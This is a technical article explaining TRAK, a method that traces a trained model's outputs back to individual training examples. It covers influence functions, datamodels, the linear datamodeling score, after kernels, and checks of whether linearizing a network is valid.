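# TRAK and related methods: tracing model behaviour to training data with randomly projected gradients

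## What the method estimates and the steps it takes

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) estimates how much each example in a training set contributed to a chosen output of the trained model. Scoring training examples in this way is called data attribution. Park, Georgiev, Ilyas, Leclerc and Madry (2023) introduced the method in *TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale*. It works on any model whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters, including the usual neural networks for images and text. Practitioners use the scores to explain odd predictions, find harmful or redundant data and decide what belongs in a dataset.

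Attribution methods that needed little compute tended to give inaccurate scores for neural networks, while the more accurate methods needed thousands of trained models. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to avoid this trade-off, and it matched the more accurate methods with only a handful of trained models. Most of its parts come from older methods of both kinds.

### What a score should predict

The method estimates a counterfactual effect: how the model's output would have differed if the training set had lacked a given example. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this version of the task "predictive data attribution". Resemblance alone is not enough to determine the effect. A training photograph can look almost identical to the one under study and still have little effect, for instance because the training set contains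 fifty near-copies of it.

The training set has $n$ examples, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each usually an input with its correct label. The model has $d$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, collected in a vector $\theta$. A loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$, and training looks for parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss small. The quantity to explain is the model output function $f(z; \theta)$, a single number computed from an example $z$ and the parameters. It might be the loss itself or, for an image classifier, the margin, which is the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for a wrong one. The example $z$ whose output we want to explain is called the target example.

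The most literal answer to the counterfactual question is the leave-one-out influence of training example $i$:

$$\text{LOO}_i(z) = f(z; \hat\theta) - f(z; \hat\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after retraining without example $i$. Written this way round, a positive value means that the presence of the example raised the output. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, subtract in the other order, so their influences have the opposite sign.

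Computing this for every example takes $n$ retrainings. Even that may not be enough for a neural network, because training runs on identical data vary with the random seed, and this variation can easily mask the effect of one image among 50,000.

### Influence functions

Suppose that each training example carries a weight in the loss, normally 1. The trained model's output then becomes a function of $n$ weights, which is also the starting point of *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). Leave-one-out influence is the drop in this function when weight $i$ goes from 1 to 0. An influence function takes the slope at 1 and extends it in a straight line down to 0, and for that one trained model suffices. The technique is an old one from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning.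 In the notation above, their approximation reads

$$f(z; \hat\theta) - f(z; \hat\theta_{-i}) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(z; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, a list of the rates at which a quantity changes with each of the $d$ parameters.

The rightmost term in the formula, $\nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on training example $i$. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The gradient tends to be large when the model does badly on the example, so outliers can have a large influence.

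The next factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse shrinks the parameter shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. The target's gradient $\nabla f(z; \hat\theta)$ then converts the shift in parameters into a change in the target's output. The factor $1/n$ is there because each example contributes $1/n$ of the average loss.

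Leaving out the Hessian seriously distorts the estimates. Koh and Liang showed this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, though many of them actually hurt its performance on that image.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Training often stops early, and the Hessian $H$ can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions. Forming and inverting $H$ also takes on the order of $nd^2 + d^3$ operations. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, $d$ is around $10^8$, so $H$ would have around $10^{16}$ entries. Koh and Liang use iterative approximations that avoid building $H$ but must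 be rerun for every target.

### Datamodels

A datamodel drops the calculus and learns the effect of the data from experiments. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, draw a random subset $S$ of the training set, often half of it, train a network from scratch on that subset and record its output on the target. They repeat this many times with new subsets. Then they fit a regression whose inputs are a row of $n$ zeros and ones, marking which examples were present, and whose answer is the recorded output:

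$$f(z; \hat\theta(S)) \;\approx\; \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i.$$

Here $\hat\theta(S)$ are the parameters after training on $S$. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$. The regression's inputs indicate only which photographs were in $S$, not their content.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the plain sums correlated at above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on fresh subsets, even though training a deep network is far more complicated than adding numbers. The success of this linear form is a large part of why later methods give each example one number and add the numbers up.

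Estimating the coefficients requires many training runs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each target has 50,000 unknown coefficients, and each training run supplies only one noisy number for estimating them. Ilyas and colleagues use a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, because they reason that a given prediction should not depend on every example. With the penalty, 10,000 trained models gave a better fit than 300,000 did without it. They still trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10. The same networks can be used for every target, and each took only 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train them all in about a week. For a model that takes at least a day to train, the same experiment would take more than a century on the same machine.

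Datamodels also differ from influence functions in that they describe the learning algorithm's average behaviour across random seeds, each of which would produce a slightly different network, rather than the behaviour of one particular trained network.

### The linear datamodeling score

The additive form also gives a way to grade any attribution method, whatever its origin. Let $\tau_i(z)$ be the score that a method gives to training example $i$ for target $z$. The method's prediction for a subset $S$ is the sum of the scores of its members. To test it, draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of equal size, retrain on each, and compare the sums with the actual outputs. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is

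$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(z; \hat\theta(S_j)) \big\}_{j=1}^m,\; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(z) \big\}_{j=1}^m \Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It runs from $-1$ for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The usual figure is an average over many targets, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets it out.

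A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Four training examples have scores 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 for some target. Someone retrains on three subsets of two examples each and gets these outputs:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| examples 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| examples 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| examples 2 and 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's formula for three items without ties gives $1 - 6(0 + 1 + 1)/(3 \cdot 8) = 0.5$. The scores ranked the best subset correctly and swapped the other two. With three subsets the LDS can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so a serious test needs many more subsets.

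The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by ten does not change it. Adding the same constant to every score does not change it either, provided the subsets are of equal size. A method can therefore have a high LDS even if its estimates of how far the output would move are badly wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether removing certain data would flip a prediction.

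### Gradients as features: the after kernel

TRAK needs few training runs because it replaces the network with a simpler model, for which a formula gives the effect of leaving out one training example. The simpler model takes the network's gradients as its inputs.

A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a number for their similarity, computed as the inner product of two feature vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up). For a neural network one natural feature vector is the gradient of the output, which gives the neural tangent kernel:

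$$K(z, z') = \nabla f(z; \theta)^\top \nabla f(z'; \theta).$$

If this number is large and positive, a small step in the parameters along the gradient of the output on $z$ raises the output on both $z$ and $z'$. This kind of similarity is more useful for attribution than pixel similarity because it reflects how the network treats the two examples.

The kernel's value depends on when in training one takes the gradients. In the theory of *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), the kernel stays constant throughout training only in the limit of an infinitely wide network. In real networks it changes. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) called the kernel computed from the parameters at the end of training the "after kernel". In telling cats from dogs, a linear classifier built on the after kernel made far fewer errors than one built on the kernel at the start. Training had improved the features,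 so it makes sense to use the later ones when explaining the trained network.

### The five steps

TRAK starts from a trained network with parameters $\hat\theta$ and proceeds as follows.

1. Linearize. Replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the trained parameters, $f(z; \theta) \approx f(z; \hat\theta) + \nabla f(z; \hat\theta)^\top (\theta - \hat\theta)$. This turns a question about retraining a neural network into one about refitting a linear model, at the risk that the real network bends where the expansion runs straight.

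2. Project. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where $k$ is far smaller than $d$, to get a short vector $\phi(z) = P\, \nabla f(z; \hat\theta)$. The matrix to invert shrinks from $d \times d$ to $k \times k$. The customary justification is that random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that preserving distances does not by itself protect the result of inverting a matrix.

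3. Score. Apply a classical approximation for leave-one-out effects in linear models. In the simplified form that TRAK uses, the score is $\tau_i(z) = -\ell'_i\, \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the projected gradient of training example $i$, $\Phi$ is the matrix with all $n$ of these as its rows, and $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to its own output. This saves all $n$ retrainings, and Tong and colleagues find the error of the leave-one-out approximation small next to the errors that linearizing and projecting can cause.

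4. Average. Repeat the work for $M$ trained models and combine the results. Averaging evens out the accidents of any one random seed, though the computing bill grows in proportion to $M$.

5. Threshold. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set to zero any that would cross it. Much of the noise in the small scores disappears, and with it any real effect that consists of many weak contributions.

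The formula in step 3 has the same structure as the influence function, with a term for the target, a term for the training example, and an inverse matrix between them that accounts for the rest of the data. The matrix here, $\Phi^\top \Phi$, is smaller than the Hessian used in the influence function, requires only first derivatives, and cannot have negative eigenvalues.

*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, still uses TRAK's projection step to compress gradients. It differs from TRAK in using cosine similarities as its scores and another kind of curvature matrix.

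The symbols keep these meanings throughout:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of training examples |
| $d$ | number of parameters in the model |
| $k$ | length of a gradient after projection |
| $M$ | number of trained models or checkpoints in the average |
| $\phi(z)$, $\phi_i$ | projected gradient of the target, and of training example $i$ |
| $\Phi$ | the $n \times k$ matrix whose rows are $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ |

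Notation differs between papers. Park and colleagues write $p$ for the number of parameters, Ilyas and colleagues write $d$ for the number of training examples, and Hu and colleagues write $m$ for the projected dimension. Readers comparing formulas across papers should check what $d$ stands for in each.

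## Checking that a linear model can stand in for the network

TRAK takes a linear model's response to removed data as the network's own. If the two respond differently, no later step repairs the scores.

### From a network to a logistic regression

The linear model comes from the Taylor expansion of the output function around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$f(z; \theta) = f(z; \hat\theta) + \nabla f(z; \hat\theta)^\top (\theta - \hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \nabla^2 f(z; \tilde\theta)\, (\theta - \hat\theta).$$

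Here $\tilde\theta$ is some point between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$. The linearized model drops the last term, which grows with the square of the distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$. For example, a toy network with one parameter, output $f = \theta^2$ and trained value $\hat\theta = 1$ has the linearized output $1 + 2(\theta - 1) = 2\theta - 1$. At $\theta = 1.1$ this gives 1.2, close to the true value of 1.21, but at $\theta = 2$ it gives 3, while the true value is 4.

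For each training example, write $g_i = \nabla f(z_i; \hat\theta)$ for the gradient and $b_i = f(z_i; \hat\theta) - g_i^\top \hat\theta$ for what remains. The linearized output is then $g_i^\top \theta + b_i$. (In the toy case, $g = 2$ and $b = -1$.) Park and colleagues put this into the usual training loss of a two-class classifier, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big[1 + \exp\big(-y_i\,(g_i^\top \theta + b_i)\big)\Big].$$

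This is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with gradients as its inputs instead of pixels or words. The offset $b_i$ varies by example but stays fixed during the fit. In practice there is no need to compute it, because the leave-one-out formula uses only each example's predicted probability, which is the same for the network and its linearization at $\hat\theta$.

Replacing the network with a linear model assumes that training reached a minimum. At $\hat\theta$ the original loss and the linearized loss have the same gradient, $\sum_i \ell'_i g_i$, where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to its output. If this gradient is zero, refitting the linear model on all the data returns $\hat\theta$, so any change in the parameters after removing an example is due to the removal. Otherwise, refitting would change the parameters even with all the data intact,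 and the leave-one-out formula does not account for that change.

Linearizing also changes the curvature of the loss. The Hessian of the network's total loss is

$$\sum_i \ell''_i\, g_i g_i^\top + \sum_i \ell'_i\, \nabla^2 f(z_i; \hat\theta),$$

and the linear model has only the first sum. This error remains even when the removal is tiny, because the wrong curvature gives the wrong parameter shift from the outset. It is small when the network fits its training examples closely, since the $\ell'_i$ are then near zero. In general it need not be small: the upper bound that Tong and colleagues derive for the linearization error is of the same order as the influence itself.

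### Three claims about linear approximation

Discussions of whether networks are "approximately linear" often run three claims together:

- A very wide network, trained in small steps, behaves like a linear model built on its gradients at initialization.
- A linear model built on the trained network's gradients predicts about as well as the network does.
- When someone removes training data, the linearized model's outputs change as the retrained network's would.

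TRAK relies on the linear model predicting how the network would behave if it were retrained with some of the data removed. Real networks' gradient features change during training, so the wide-network claim can't guarantee this. If the features never changed, the network would use the same ones after any retraining. A linear model that matches the network trained on the full dataset can still be wrong about one retrained on half of it, because the retrained network would learn new features while the linear model keeps the old ones.

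*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) lists TRAK among the methods that assume a nearly constant kernel throughout training, but TRAK expands around the end of training, so the kernel may have changed a great deal beforehand. The paper finds that a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets language models combine information across a text, never reaches a nearly constant kernel at realistic sizes. This does not by itself rule out TRAK for language models, because TRAK depends more on how much the features would differ if the training data did. The paper comes closer to measuring this with "influence malleability", which it uses as a sign of sensitivity to training data and which was two to nine times higher for attention than for standard networks.

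### How the kernel changes during training

The claim that wide networks behave like linear models is mathematically correct. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that any architecture enters the linear regime in suitable limits. It adds that linearized networks miss much of the feature learning that ordinary networks do, and that theories based on linearized networks often overestimate how much data a network needs.

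Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when the useful features appear. They trained a small image network, ResNet20, normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then replaced it with its linear Taylor expansion at that point and trained only the linear model. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched training the network normally for all 200. So the features for a good linear model are in place well before training ends, although the kernel kept changing slowly and steadily.

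The early epochs are a problem for attribution. Fort and colleagues also copied a network partway through training and continued training the copies with different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them. Later copies ended in the same region. Retraining from scratch on a subset repeats this unstable phase, and a Taylor expansion around one finished network gives little information about a network in another region. Lowering the learning rate did not solve the problem, since ordinary training still beat linearized training in those first epochs, even with very small steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK models only the later, more settled stage.

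Changes in the kernel can matter even late in training. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the test loss of an image network trained on CIFAR-5m, a much larger synthetic version of CIFAR-10, fell faster than its after kernel predicted.

### Does the kernel predict what the network predicts?

Long's experiments tested after kernels on two pairs of handwritten digits (3 against 8 and 5 against 6) and on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters. At several points in training, Long computed the kernel, fitted a maximum-margin linear classifier on it and measured the test error, averaging over ten runs. Where the kernel improved on its initial version, most of the gain came within a few epochs. The linear classifier made fewer test errors than the network that supplied its features for a good while before the network caught up. This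 result favours TRAK because it suggests that much of later training amounts to fitting a linear model on features that have largely stopped changing.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) studied larger networks already trained on ImageNet, a big photo collection. They compared the test error of three ways of adapting the networks to new datasets: ordinary fine-tuning, regression on the gradient kernel, and regression on the last layer's activations.

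| Test error | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | ResNet-101 on Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the last layer | 14.0% | 33.9% | 9.7% | 33.7% |
| Regression on the gradient kernel | 6.7% | 19.0% | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.3% | 15.9% | 5.6% | 15.3% |

These kernels use gradients from before fine-tuning, so they are not after kernels for the new task. They still achieve most of the fine-tuned network's performance.

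However, two models can have the same test error but make their mistakes on different photographs. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore compared the models example by example. They fitted a linear classifier on a normalized version of the after kernel, then ranked the test examples by each model's confidence in the correct class. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the two models order 85% of pairs of examples the same way. Over eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and the two models' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

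Their results for BERT, a language model, on judging whether sentences are grammatical show that kernels with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how well they stand in for the network. The full-gradient kernel reached a $\tau$ of 0.81, a randomly projected version 0.80 and a last-layer kernel only 0.52, although all three had accuracies within about 0.1 points of the network's.

None of these experiments removes data, but *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) comes closer by varying the size of the training set. When an after kernel was taken from a network trained on $n$ examples and fitted on the same examples, it nearly matched the network's accuracy. But the kernel itself kept improving as $n$ grew, so no single kernel accounted for the benefit of more data.

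This suggests that TRAK will tend to underestimate the damage from removing a large share of the training data, because its linear model keeps features learned from the full dataset even when it is used to predict the result of training on only half the data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) can easily miss this error, because shifting the predictions for all the subsets by the same amount doesn't change their ranks.

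### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning should suit the linear approximation better, because the network starts from pretrained parameters and may not move far from them, and retraining on a subset starts from those same parameters.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model of about $10^8$ parameters. They fine-tuned it on 16 or 64 examples per label and phrased each task as filling in a missing word. They say training shows "kernel behavior" if a first-order expansion describes the change in outputs and the gradients stay about the same as before fine-tuning.

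Kernel regression consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, but only eight tasks consistently showed kernel behavior. The thresholds were also loose. A task passed the linearity test if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On movie-review sentiment with 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. On TREC, a question-classification task, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%.

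TREC, MPQA (the polarity of short phrases) and three tasks about the relation between two sentences (MNLI, SNLI and QNLI) consistently showed no kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task, so the model has to change more during training. The kernel solved AG News, a topic-classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, did not behave like the kernel. They attribute this to the best-performing learning rate being too large.

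Adam also calls for a different kernel. Early in training, with a small learning rate, it moves each parameter by roughly the same amount and keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained parameters, the matching kernel is

$$K(z, z') = \nabla f(z; \theta_0)^\top\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(z'; \theta_0)\big),$$

where $z'$ is the training example. Swapping the two examples changes the value, which makes the regression harder to solve, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a version with signs on both sides. Neither version describes Adam late in training. TRAK's ordinary inner products correspond to plain gradient descent, and some later methods for language models correct the gradients for the optimizer.

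How far these results carry is in dispute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites them as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, read the same experiments as showing that linearity sometimes fails to appear, and they propose to enforce it. They add a penalty of strength $\mu$ on the distance from the pretrained parameters. For squared loss and smooth outputs, the distance after training time $t$ then satisfies

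$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\, \|f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\|\, \frac{1 - e^{-\mu t}}{\mu}.$$

$\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the parameters, and $\|f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\|$ measures how wrong the pretrained model was on the new data. Without the penalty, the last factor is $t$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $t = 50$, it is about 9.9 instead of 50. Even with the penalty, the bound on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized outputs grows with training time, and too strong a penalty hurts performance. The best candidate for linearization is therefore a model that was already good at the task and was fine-tuned briefly.

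### Full gradients or only the last layer

Using only the last layer would reduce computation throughout. Its gradients are the activations that feed into it, and a classifier's raw scores are linear in that layer's weights, so their Taylor expansion has no error.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK on full gradients with TRAK on these last-layer features, averaging over 100 models each time. The test was the LDS, which does involve retraining on subsets:

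| Task | Full gradients | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10) | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI, with BERT | 0.589 | 0.195 |

The last-layer version loses more than half of the score on every task, although it is exactly linear. Retraining changes every layer, but a linear model of the last layer treats the others as fixed. Long found that the last-layer kernel closely approximated the full after kernel in convolutional networks, but not in fully connected networks on the digit tasks.

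Engel and colleagues found a starker failure when they put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same target label. On test images with the square, a surrogate built on the full-gradient kernel had almost the same accuracy as the network, but the last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 81 points lower than the network's.

QNLI is a reason not to read the kernel tests too strictly. It is one of the tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found no consistent kernel behavior, yet it has the highest LDS in the table. The models and amounts of data differed, and scores on different tasks are not strictly comparable, but TRAK can evidently rank subsets usefully on a task that failed a more demanding linearity test.

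### When to expect failure

The most obvious threat to the linear approximation is a large change to the training data. When the parameters move twice as far, the linear term doubles and the neglected term roughly quadruples. Scores that predict the effect of removing 50 images may therefore fail to predict the effect of removing a whole class, which could also change the features that the network learns.

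A linear model can also be a poor stand-in while the network's features are still changing. Park and colleagues computed TRAK on CIFAR-10 from networks stopped at different points in training, each time using 100 models and gradients projected to length 1,000. The LDS was 0.100 after one epoch, 0.204 after 5 and 0.308 after 25.

If training stops far from a minimum, the total gradient is nonzero and the $\ell'_i$ are large, so the leave-one-out formula ignores real movement in the parameters and the linear model has the wrong curvature. A training loss that is still falling steadily is one warning sign. Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, is another, because at the end of training it balances a nonzero data gradient.

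### A cheap check

The check that Malladi and colleagues used for fine-tuning adapts well to TRAK. It needs two short training runs and no attribution scores.

1. Start from $\hat\theta$ and continue training briefly on a random subset, with every layer free to move. Call the result $\theta_S$.
2. Start from $\hat\theta$ again and train for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, on the full dataset. Call the result $\theta_F$. This run is the control for movement that has nothing to do with the missing data.
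3. For a few hundred target examples, compute the actual difference $\Delta(z) = f(z; \theta_S) - f(z; \theta_F)$ and the linearized difference $\hat\Delta(z) = \nabla f(z; \hat\theta)^\top (\theta_S - \theta_F)$. Automatic differentiation gives the second directly, as a Jacobian-vector product, without storing any gradients.
4. Compute the relative error, $\sum_z (\Delta(z) - \hat\Delta(z))^2 \,/\, \sum_z \Delta(z)^2$.

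An error of 0 means perfect prediction, while an error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing changes. Repeating the check with subsets that leave out 1%, 10% and 50% of the data shows roughly how much can be removed before the error climbs and the linear model becomes unreliable. Plotting $\hat\Delta$ against $\Delta$ is also useful, because a straight line with the wrong slope means that the rankings may still be right even though the predicted sizes are off.

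This tests the expansion only along the path taken in training the real network. Testing whether the linear model would follow the same path requires training the linearized model itself on the subset and on the full data, with the same steps, and comparing the difference in its outputs with $\Delta(z)$.

A bad result is good grounds for distrusting the scores. A good result is weaker evidence, because a short run from $\hat\theta$ stays close to the original network and skips the unstable early phase. One full training run on half the data can partly fill this gap. Compute the kernel matrix $K$ of the original network on a few hundred examples and the matrix $K'$ of the new one, and compare them with the distance that Fort and colleagues used:

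$$1 - \frac{\langle K, K' \rangle}{\|K\|\, \|K'\|},$$

where $\langle K, K' \rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products and $\|K\| = \sqrt{\langle K, K \rangle}$. The distance is 0 if the matrices are proportional. It needs a baseline, namely the distance between two networks trained on the full data with different random seeds. If halving the data moves the kernel much further than changing the seed does, the linear model is using features that the retrained network would not have.

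## Choosing the model output to explain

The same network can pass the linearity check for one output function and fail it for another. In logistic regression, for instance, the raw score is exactly linear in the parameters, while the probability computed from it flattens out near 0 and 1. TRAK asks three things of the output function $f$:

- It should be close to linear in the parameters, or the Taylor expansion will be poor.
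- It should be close to additive in the training examples, because the method predicts a subset's output by adding up scores. Park and colleagues note that an output without this property limits how well any additive attribution method can do.
- The training loss should be a convex function of $f$, because the leave-one-out formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss.

The convexity condition applies only to the training examples, whose outputs the linear model has to fit. For the target, $f$ is the quantity to be explained and can be any differentiable function of the parameters, as in the general definition in *Concept Influence* (2026). TRAK normally uses the same function for both, but it doesn't have to.

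### The log-odds margin

Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Park and colleagues use its log-odds, which they call the margin:

$$f = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Rearranging gives $e^{-f} = (1-p)/p$, and therefore $1 + e^{-f} = 1/p$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then

$$L = -\log p = \log\frac{1}{p} = \log\big(1 + e^{-f}\big).$$

This is the logistic regression loss for an example with label 1. A problem with a thousand classes becomes a single two-class problem in which every example has the label "correct". The identical labels are not a problem, because the leave-one-out formula uses a label only through $p$. The loss is also convex in $f$, with second derivative $p(1-p)$. The alternative is to split a problem with $c$ classes into about $c^2$ two-class problems, or around a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

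With more than two classes, the shortcut introduces a small error because the margin is a curved function of the network's raw class scores (the logits), and linearizing it ignores the curvature. This matters little for examples that the network fits well.

Computing the margin from $p$ is risky. Suppose that the logits are 12 for the correct class and 1 and 0 for the others. Then $1-p$ is about 0.00002, and in 16-bit arithmetic $p$ rounds to exactly 1, which makes the margin infinite. The safe way is to work from the logits $s_j$, with $y$ for the correct class:

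$$f = s_y - \log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s_j}.$$

In the example this gives $12 - \log(e + 1) \approx 10.7$. Code can compute the log term by setting the correct class's logit to minus infinity in a copy of the logits and applying a standard log-sum-exp routine, which subtracts the largest entry before exponentiating. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) instead sums over all classes and then subtracts the correct class's term inside the logarithm. The two forms are mathematically equal, but that subtraction loses precision when the correct class dominates the sum.

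Ilyas and colleagues use a simpler margin, which subtracts only the highest incorrect-class logit from the correct-class logit. The two definitions are identical for two classes and differ by at most $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ for ten.

### Margin, loss, probability and raw logit

Differentiating $L = \log(1 + e^{-f})$ gives $\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla f$, so the loss gradient points opposite to the margin gradient and is $1-p$ times as long. The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,\nabla f$.

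| Output | Value at $p = 0.6$ | Gradient, as a multiple of $\nabla f$ | Value at $p = 0.999$ | Gradient, as a multiple of $\nabla f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.405 | 1 | 6.907 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.511 | −0.4 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

If the two examples have margin gradients of equal length, the loss gradient of the confidently predicted one is 400 times shorter. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor for language models and warns that cross-entropy can suppress the attribution signal from confidently predicted tokens (words or pieces of words).

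For a single target, though, the factor is a constant, so it rescales all the scores equally and, apart from the change of sign, leaves the ranking of the training examples unchanged. It matters when adding up gradients from several targets or tokens, because those the model predicts confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient of a summed loss.

On the training side, TRAK multiplies each example's margin gradient by $1-p_i$. By the chain rule, this product is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, which is appropriate because an example affects training through its loss. Replacing the margin with the loss therefore mainly changes $\Phi^\top\Phi$, the matrix that TRAK inverts. Each training example's gradient enters this matrix with weight $(1-p_i)^2$ instead of full weight. That weight is 0.16 at $p_i = 0.6$ and one millionth at $p_i = 0.999$. If the loss is used and the network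 fits nearly all of its training data, the matrix is close to zero in many directions and its inverse becomes unstable.

The raw logit of the correct class does not flatten out, but it leaves out the other classes' logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises this output by 5 without changing any prediction. A training example that raises the logits of the correct class and its closest rival equally would therefore look helpful when it is not.

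### How much to linearize

Park and colleagues describe choosing $f$ as linearizing as much of the model as possible, "but not too much". The trade-off is visible in the training loss's Hessian, which has two parts. Linearizing $f$ keeps the first, $\sum_i \ell''_i\, g_i g_i^\top$, and drops the second, which comes from the curvature of $f$.

At one extreme, nothing is linearized. The Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation, has to handle all the non-linearity in both the network and the loss. It needs both parts of the Hessian, which has negative eigenvalues, so the method is essentially the Hessian-based influence function.

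At the other extreme, $f$ is the loss itself. Park and colleagues object that the loss is too non-linear in the parameters to approximate linearly. A more basic problem is that if $f = L$, then $\ell''_i = 0$ and the first part of the Hessian disappears as well. The linearized training loss is then a sloping plane with no minimum, so the linearized model cannot be refit. The margin is between these extremes because it linearizes the network but keeps the curvature of $\log(1 + e^{-f})$.

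The objection has less force in practice because methods that use loss gradients invert the empirical Fisher matrix rather than a zero matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradients, and it is a usable substitute for the curvature even though this derivation does not produce it. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write TRAK-like scores using the gradient of the margin for the target and loss gradients for the training examples.

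### What the comparisons show

The best direct evidence for using the margin as the output to explain in classifiers comes from work on datamodels. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on one fixed random subset of CIFAR-10 and recorded four outputs for every test image: whether the answer was correct, the probability of the correct class, the loss and their version of the margin. They then tested whether each output was normally distributed (bell-shaped) across the networks, which suits least-squares regression. Almost every image failed the test for the first three outputs, while the results for the margin matched what would be expected from normal data. In addition, more than 30% of the test images were always classified correctly or always incorrectly, so correctness gave a regression no variation to learn from on those images. Ilyas and colleagues call the test a heuristic, since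 passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit.

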